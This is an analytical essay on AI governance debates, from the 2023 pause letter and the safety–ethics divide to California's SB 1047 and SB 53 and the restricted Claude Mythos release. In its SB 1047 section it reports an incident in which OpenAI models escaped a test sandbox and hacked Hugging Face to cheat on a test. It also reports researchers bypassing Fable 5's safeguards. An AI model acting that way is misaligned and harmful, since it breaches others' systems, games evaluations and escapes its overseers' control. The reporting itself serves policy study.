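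They named three such harms: companies exploited workers and took data to build their products, synthetic media spread through the information people rely on, and a few people gained power at everyone else's expense. They argued that the letter made this worse by describing software as "powerful digital minds", because such language leads people to trust the output too much and to blame the machine for what a company has done. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, and called that view a dangerous ideology.

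They wanted laws that would make AI developers disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for their products' output. They also wanted artists, gig workers and migrants under automated surveillance to have a say. They objected to treating larger models as inevitable and letting society choose only how fast they arrive. A six-month pause would only delay those models, so it would not affect the decisions they most wanted to change.

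Mitchell made a similar complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The institute answered that work on present risks was compatible with work on future ones, citing its support for the European Union's AI Act and for action against misleading claims about AI. In its letter, it had also asked for liability rules and for watermarks that identify synthetic media. The four critics' claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong, since they themselves welcomed the watermarks, but they were right that it did not cover exploited workers or the taking of data.

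The distraction argument also assumes that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other, which neither side tested. Public alarm about AI could instead make legislators more willing to act on both. The interviews with signatories give this some support, since many had used the letter to draw attention to present problems. But the signatories' motives did not determine how newspapers covered the letter or what legislators concluded from it.

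### The objection from LeCun and Ng

Andrew Ng, the founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, also argued that speculative fears distract people from real problems. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, he listed bias, job losses and concentrated power among those problems and thanked Bender for criticizing the letter. But while Bender and her co-authors asked governments to restrain the companies, Ng feared that a pause would delay valuable products in education and health care.

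Ng and LeCun argued against the pause in an April 2023 conversation, published as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. LeCun called the proposal a new wave of "obscurantism" because he thought it would slow the growth of knowledge, including what is needed to make AI safer. He supported regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but not research and development. He thought the authorities should stop a product if a small trial revealed real harm.

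He also thought it was too early to worry about the greatest danger the letter described. He expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades, but nobody yet had a design for such a machine, so nobody could make it safe. He compared trying to do so to designing seatbelts before anyone had invented the car. He also did not think that intelligence would bring a wish to dominate. He argued that humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species, and that engineers could give machines other objectives.

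LeCun's distinction between products and research is harder to apply than it sounds. In the same conversation he said that OpenAI's work on its GPT models was product development, so by his own account the letter was aimed mainly at products. He wanted to wait for a trial to reveal harm before intervening, while the institute wanted developers to show that a model would be safe before they trained it. Waiting for trials works well for faults that appear on a small scale and that engineers can correct, but it offers less protection against a system that behaves well in trials and fails later.

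The institute had compared its proposal to the pause in genetic research that preceded the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA. Ng rejected the comparison. He said that laboratory viruses could plausibly escape and infect people, but that an AI outwitting humanity was implausible for decades or longer. In any case, he said, governments could order companies to switch off their servers. Such an order would work for models that companies host, but not for models with open weights.

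### Whether a pause could work

Ng also thought the pause was impractical, because laboratories and countries were competing too hard to stop voluntarily. He thought a law forcing them to stop would be even worse. The institute replied that very few companies would have to agree, and that they might privately welcome a joint pause because each was afraid of stopping alone. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. These arguments answer the objection about competition only if each company can check that the others have stopped. The letter called for a system to track computing power, which could have made this possible, but nobody had built one.

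The pause could also be criticized as too short. Ng doubted that six months would matter when human-level AI was perhaps fifty years away. The institute conceded that its governance proposals would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the study of extinction risk from AI, thought the pause far too weak. According to Roytburg and Miller, he holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would cause human extinction. If he is right, six months spent writing safety rules would only postpone the disaster, because developers would then return to the same methods. He and Ng both expected a six-month pause to achieve little, although Ng thought catastrophe very unlikely and Yudkowsky thought it nearly certain without a much longer halt. Later calls for an outright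 ban on superintelligence were closer to Yudkowsky's position than to the letter's.

### Which harms come first, and what counts as proof

When an audience member asked LeCun why he and Bengio disagreed, he mentioned politics before technology. He said that Bengio considered it intrinsically bad for companies to control AI for profit, while LeCun himself thought such control needed regulation but was not necessarily wrong. Bengio might describe his own motives differently from how LeCun, his friend, described them. But the answer shows that LeCun, one of the letter's leading opponents, thought the disagreement was partly about values.

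The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety has a similar structure. Roytburg and Miller describe safety researchers as treating alignment (making AI act according to human values) mainly as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as treating it as a problem of justice. Safety researchers tend to ask whether a system will pursue its designers' intended goal, while ethics researchers ask who chose the goal and who will suffer from it. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, the harm has identifiable victims, and ethics researchers see no good reason to make them wait while others study a catastrophe that may never happen. Safety researchers reply that nobody could repair a catastrophe afterwards, so the work of preventing one has to come first.

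The two fields also rely on different evidence. A researcher can document a biased decision by examining a program's records or interviewing the people affected. Nobody can observe human extinction in advance, so safety researchers depend on theoretical arguments, probability estimates and experiments with current models. This looks like speculation to some ethics researchers, especially when the argument assumes abilities that existing products lack, while some safety researchers think that demanding documented harm means waiting until it is too late.

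Researchers from different disciplines also disagree about evidence. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Most agreed that studies of human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments, provide useful evidence about AI's harms. Technical researchers tended to value these studies less than others and collaborated less often outside their discipline. Several technical interviewees nevertheless criticised their own field's habit of reducing a complicated harm to a single score. Bo and colleagues grouped people by discipline, not by safety or ethics camp, and recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two camps together. Their sample may therefore understate the distance between the camps.

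### How far apart the two fields are

To study co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They searched the papers for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% matched only ethics terms, and 9.5% matched both. They labelled authors in the same way and mapped the links between the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers.

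Their main result was that 83% of those links stayed within one group. But 51% of authors in the network counted as mixed because their papers used terms from both lists. That makes it hard to see the groups as sealed off from each other, although a few shared terms don't show that an author works seriously in both fields. The groups were also less separated by co-authorship distance than the 83% figure suggests. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety but only 15.0% within ethics. By seven steps, the separation was no longer statistically significant.

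Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connection depends heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than from a divide between the fields. Their results support a separation that is real but moderate.

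Co-authorship can't show whether researchers read or argue with the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined the papers themselves, 1,775 from two ethics conferences and 1,780 from safety research. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it discussed the other field's positions (engagement) and how far it brought the two fields' concerns together (integration). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, and the combinations of high and low scores gave four forms of engagement.

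| Form | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In compartmentalised coexistence, a paper mentions the other field's concerns alongside its own but does not discuss that field's positions. Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly while working on a shared problem, and radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. The distraction argument is one example of such confrontation. It was prominent in the debate over the letter but is rare in the research literature.

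Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from irrelevance, so the 95.4% of all papers that fell under disengagement is not a measure of hostility. A paper about a statistical fault in image recognition may have no reason to mention the other field. The scores are also uncertain. The two researchers checked 272 papers and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final level of agreement is not a fully independent check.

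### Where the agendas overlap

People who reject the choice between present and future harms can point to problems that both fields study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both work on explaining how models reach decisions, unreliable benchmarks, misuse and weak regulation. Among the 163 papers not classed as disengagement, about three-quarters from each field dealt with what safety tests can establish. If a developer's tests don't measure what they are meant to measure, they may miss both discrimination and dangerous abilities.

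The two sides' policy proposals also overlap. The March letter called for independent audits and liability for harm, while its critics wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for their products. A law requiring disclosure, audits and liability would give both sides part of what they asked for without settling whether extinction is likely. Roytburg and Miller go further and treat broad support for the pause itself as common ground, but that is hard to reconcile with the response of the four *Stochastic Parrots* authors.

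Even where the two fields share a problem, the same solution may not work for both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups, so a safeguard against one harm can worsen another. The overlap also doesn't settle which work a government with limited money should fund first. The papers that engage with the other field come close to the argument over the pause when they discuss competition between developers. They largely agree that racing undermines safety precautions, and disagree mainly about whether companies and states could make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate.

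## California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), introduced by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. The bill would have made two of the pause letter's requests compulsory: independent audits and liability for harm. Several researchers who had argued over the letter took opposing sides again. They were now arguing about a legal text, so readers can check many of their claims against its wording.

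### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

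The duties concerned "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which served as a simple test of marginal risk.

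Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety plan with any secrets removed. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm or materially help someone else to cause one. The developer also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The strictest clause prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, but the bill set no threshold for what counted as unreasonable. No agency had to approve a release. The developer would judge the risk itself, and the state's attorney general could challenge that judgement in court.

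From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30% for later violations. If that computation cost $200 million, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. Courts could also have awarded damages, or ordered a developer to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

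Wiener had already softened the bill. A June draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed, required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, and created a Frontier Model Division to oversee them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, listed the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in liability law, and removed both the planned division and the threat of perjury charges for false compliance statements. They also limited penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

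### Supporters and opponents

Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They called it the "bare minimum" because it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. They thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years, and did not trust companies with so much money at stake to take enough care voluntarily. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters also argued that most developers had already committed to similar measures, in promises to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

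About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill in September. Their statement, which appears in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), said that companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Some signatories contradicted their own employer, which makes the statement more informative than a company's endorsement. But the signatories were self-selected, so their number is weak evidence of what their colleagues thought.

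In a letter dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It particularly valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans, since nothing then prevented them from misleading the public about their tests. It still worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of the same date, arguing that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government.

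Among researchers, the best-known opponents were LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford University. Li argued in an August 2024 Fortune commentary that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict and would damage open-source development and university research. Ng objected to regulating models instead of their uses, and LeCun thought supporters had exaggerated how quickly AI would improve.

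### Open models and universities

Li's main worry about open models was the shutdown requirement, which she called a kill switch. She thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer could later turn off. But the bill applied the requirement only to training and to copies the developer controlled, so copies on other people's machines were exempt. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point against Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*, and the Assembly committee had given a similar assurance seven weeks before her article.

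The bill's ban on unsafe releases would have made it harder to publish a dangerous model's weights than to host the model, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A developer's tests would have had to cover what other people might do to the model, including fine-tuning it and removing its safeguards.

Bengio accepted this in a reply to Li, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), which Wiener's office helped to arrange. He wrote that compliance would not be a formality for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. Li was therefore right that the bill could restrict open models, but wrong about how it would do so. Bengio considered that restriction one of the bill's merits. He wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk was acceptable, because otherwise the most reckless company would decide for everyone.

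Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but feared that they would cross it if governments gave universities more money. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who shared the bill's aim of accountability, told Fortune (2024) that public or philanthropic organisations might train models large enough to be covered. In 2024 the bill was more likely to harm universities indirectly. Academics study models that companies publish, and Ng argued that compliance costs would lead companies to publish fewer of them. The bill also offered universities a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, although the legislature would still have had to fund it.

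### Models or uses

In Time, Ng raised an objection that would apply to any law of this type. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that legislators should regulate the bomb, because the motor's manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will put the motor in one. He wanted laws against particular harmful applications, and noted that the US government had begun to address sexual deepfakes and fake product reviews this way.

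The comparison works well for harms that depend on the setting, such as discrimination by a hiring program, because the employer chooses how to use the program and can be sued. It works less well for the harms SB 1047 addresses. Using a biological weapon is already a serious crime, so another law against it would hardly deter someone willing to commit mass murder. If a model causes damage while acting on its own, there may be no user to blame. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued that once a developer has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce restrictions on what people do with it, let alone on what the system itself does.

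The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to give the guarantee that Ng said no manufacturer could give. A developer was responsible only if its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. Ng's complaint that developers found the requirements ambiguous was stronger. Anthropic acknowledged in its letter that ways of reducing AI risk were still research problems. A developer could have tested its model conscientiously without knowing whether a court would consider the tests adequate.

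The bill's treatment of modified models was also confusing. It made developers responsible for modified copies of their models, but its definition of a fine-tuned copy mentioned only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out a copy that somebody had cheaply retrained to ignore its safeguards, even though developers had to consider such changes in their tests.

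### How much evidence a law needs

LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat, he was responding to the employees' statement, and he blamed their inexperience and their overestimates of how far ahead their employers were. Ng wanted more research to identify harms before legislators acted. In the earlier formula, LeCun mainly disputed the chance of catastrophe (p), while Ng also stressed the cost of the restriction (c).

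Bengio and colleagues admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered them probable enough to justify testing. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being responsible for preventing them. But companies would have to pay for audits and lawyers even if the danger were imaginary. Under the bill, a developer could still have released a large model if its tests found no dangerous abilities, and those tests would have produced some of the evidence that Ng wanted.

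A later incident is evidence against LeCun's view of near-term progress. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026). The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped them. The incident fell far short of a critical harm, but it involved hacking and unsupervised action, the abilities behind two of the bill's categories.

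### Whether a state should act alone

OpenAI argued that the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. It said everyone's oversight would suffer if states competed for the few available specialists. It also raised concerns about inconsistent state laws and about engineers leaving California in large numbers.

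Bengio and colleagues also would have preferred a federal law, but thought Congress was too gridlocked to pass one. Anthropic agreed that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Bengio and colleagues also pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. A company could still have refused to release its models there, a possibility OpenAI raised in its letter.

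The bill addressed some of the concern about conflicting rules. It did not apply where federal law overrode it, and its audit rules had to be consistent with federal guidance. But it could not prevent other states from passing different laws.

### The governor's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it selected models by cost and computing power instead of actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

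He was right that the bill left a gap for small models. The state agency could not lower the $100 million threshold, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train. Such models become more likely as training gets cheaper. But closing the gap would mean testing many more models, including those of the startups and universities that Li wanted to protect. Training cost is a crude guide to danger, but developers know it in advance, while they can learn the actual risk only by testing.

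Newsom accepted only some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected OpenAI's main objection, writing that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence. He then appointed a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to advise on a better approach.

### What a narrower law could win

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which drew on that group's recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. It mainly requires developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk, an approach that many AI researchers have also favored in interviews. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

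| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Release | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Developer must publish a transparency report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement |
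| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Legislators weakened even this bill before passing it. One draft would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the committee. For the largest companies, this is a much weaker deterrent than SB 1047's penalties. The law relies more on public scrutiny and on protecting employees who report dangers.

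New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

### Who changed sides

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who briefly advised the White House on AI, had been a prominent critic of SB 1047. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he put the probability that SB 53 would become law at about 75%. He also praised the new bill for its restraint and respect for technical reality. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED.

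It is less clear that Li changed her position. Transformer reports that the recommendations of the advisory group she led mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, but leading the group does not mean she endorsed the law that followed.

OpenAI's position changed the most. In 2024 it opposed a bill that would have required annual audits, and in August 2025 OpenAI (2025) was still warning Newsom about a patchwork of state rules, although its letter did not name SB 53. In August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request that developers monitor models for dangerous conduct during training and testing. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that in September 2026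 it also backed a California bill on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 is state legislation that regulates models instead of uses. Ball and OpenAI accepted it anyway, so neither feature can have been decisive for them. The resistance to SB 1047 more likely came from its ban on unsafe releases and its larger penalties, which SB 53 left out. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret than Ball's, because by 2026 the company was responding to its own security failure as well as to a milder law. Ng's objection to regulating a general-purpose technology also applies to SB 53.

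The lawmakers behind the new laws do not think the laws are enough. On 3 September 2026, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint limit on the pace of AI development that outsiders could verify and that would last until safety research had overtaken work on more capable models. They still wanted government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. None of their laws gave them the power to order such a slowdown, so it had to be voluntary.

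## Claude Mythos, a model held back by its maker and a government

The state laws that followed SB 1047 let developers decide whether to release a model. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Two months later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, then asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Researchers could now argue about restrictions on models that already existed, with some evidence of their effects.

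| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, withholds it from general release and gives it to selected partners |
| 2 June | Anthropic admits about 150 more organisations; President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
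| 12 June | The government suspends foreign nationals' access to both models; Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic restores access the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### Anthropic's decision in April

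Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives the model's skill in cybersecurity as the main reason for withholding it. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. The same skill could help companies repair their products or help criminals attack them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained that they worried most about its use in attacks, because the model could turn a flaw into a complete attack.

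The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model that could take over a simulated company network from start to finish. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and that nobody was defending the network.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme that let selected organisations use the model for defensive work. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It hoped to release models of this class to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

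Anthropic states in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. Its assessment under the policy found that these risks remained low. The policy may have a gap, since it would have permitted a release that Anthropic itself thought unwise, or it may cover only disasters larger than a wave of cyberattacks. Either way, Anthropic withheld the model on its own judgement.

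### Why defenders might need the model first

When engineers learn of a flaw in their software, they have to write a repair, test it, publish it and wait for customers to install it. An attacker needs only a working attack. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, turned this race into a mathematical game. An AI developer decides when a defender and an attacker each get a new model. The two sides then compete over a set of software flaws, and the model they hold determines their chance of completing each step. Once the defender has published a repair, an attack does damage of

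d × (1 − ρ × t),

where d is the damage when nobody has installed the repair, ρ is the share of users who install it in each round of the game, and t is the number of rounds since publication. The damage stops at zero once everyone has installed it. Suppose d is 100 and a tenth of users install the repair each round. An attack five rounds after publication does damage of 50, and an attack after ten rounds does none. Even a short lead can therefore be valuable.

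If the developer gives the model to the attacker and the defender at the same time, both work faster, but the attacker still has less to do. If it gives the model to neither, the defender gains no advantage. Landolt and colleagues found that giving the defender early access was also best for the developer, after accounting for its losses from delaying the public release.

Their result depends on how much faster the model makes each side, figures they took from a panel of language models imitating a Delphi study. The game also has only one defender, so it cannot represent a release that gives only some defenders early access. Most organisations that needed protection in 2026 were not Glasswing partners and had to wait for the partners to publish repairs. A published repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The game does account for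 this danger, which is greatest for organisations that install updates slowly.

The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day of the announcement, in a post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

By contrast, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic had published totals without the details others would need to check them. The EFF had made a similar complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, when journalists could try the full model and academics could not. Anthropic had given some outsiders, including government testers, access to Mythos, but it had chosen them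 itself.

Three days after Schneier's post, the research group Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI considered the evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws much less clear. Disclosures from a group of large organisations rose steeply in April and May, but Anthropic had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked open-source software, received five reports from Mythos, and only one described a real security flaw, which was minor.

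Even if Schneier is right that other models find flaws equally well, Anthropic could still have had good reason to withhold this one, because Cheng and colleagues worried most about its ability to build attacks. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were more than hype and that wide access would force companies to repair software much faster. Schneier's complaint about missing details is harder to answer. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so outsiders need a way to check the claim.

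### Whether the delay helped

The first figures suggested that finding flaws had become much easier than repairing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic noted that many repairs were not yet due, because the industry usually allows 90 days, but admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system.

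The gap was still wide about five months after the launch. Patrick Garrity (2026), writing for the security firm VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The ledger listed 2,736 of the 26,153 findings that Anthropic claimed, and it marked 202 as repaired. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Among the flaws that both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

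Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings were genuine, because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings than repaired ones. That comparison is weak evidence because the 245 withdrawals made up only 9% of the ledger, and maintainers had not yet resolved most of the rest. His stronger point is that about nine-tenths of the findings had not reached anyone who could repair the software, and maintainers cannot use a head start to fix flaws they have not heard about.

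The large partners did better with their own products. Mosk, at Queen Mary University of London, compared the launch partners and IBM with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which could not get the model. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This fits Anthropic's explanation that companies fix their own code faster than volunteers can handle outside reports.

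Mosk also found that the share of the partners' flaws exploited within a month of disclosure, which had been 1.4%, fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. The fall is less impressive than it sounds, because the number of exploited flaws did not change when he compared the partners with large companies outside China. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 flaws and defenders then disclose 1,500 more that attackers never exploit, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.56% even though attackers exploit just as many flaws.

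The study is still good evidence against one fear about Glasswing, that publishing so many flaws would give attackers more to exploit. It is weaker evidence that the delay prevented attacks, because nobody knows how many of the extra flaws criminals would have found. Mosk also could not observe whether customers installed the repairs. Because he compared companies with and without the model, his results can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released it to everyone.

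In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited flaws found with AI tools at close to the rate for all flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 14 exploited flaws among the 1,061 found with these tools. But Mythos Preview was unavailable to the public throughout those months, so the figure is a poor guide to what attackers could have done with the model.

### Who was left out

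Even before Mythos, Anthropic's terms excluded companies controlled from China or Russia. Mosk argues that the restricted release therefore made software security more unequal across countries. Some of the excluded companies, such as Huawei and Lenovo, sell products worldwide, so their customers elsewhere also missed the protection. Supporters of the restriction could reply that giving the model to companies in those countries would have made their governments more likely to obtain it.

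The launch also left out independent researchers who are paid for each valid report of a flaw in a company's software. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They were no less likely to remain active. Less protected companies may have benefited from the extra attention. But fewer outsiders were now checking some of the world's most widely used software, so the public depended more on what the partners chose to disclose.

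In October 2026, Anthropic widened access by introducing three levels for security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work but still need the company's approval. At the launch in April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind, an arrangement that would answer part of the criticism.

### The directive of 12 June

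Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests, so Anthropic offered it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order applied even to the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

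The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending a closed model with the marginal-risk argument that researchers had used to defend open weights.

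If Anthropic's tests were accurate, that bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Officials may have been more worried that somebody would find a worse one. Anthropic itself had said that no developer could make a model completely resistant to bypasses, and that someone would probably find a much broader one eventually. It argued that several layers of safeguards and close monitoring made the remaining risk acceptable.

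The order was also poorly matched to the danger. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described it as an escalation in the use of export controls. These controls restrict what foreigners can obtain, but a bypass would be just as useful to an American criminal. Read literally, the order let that criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a foreign engineer who wanted to repair a hospital's software.

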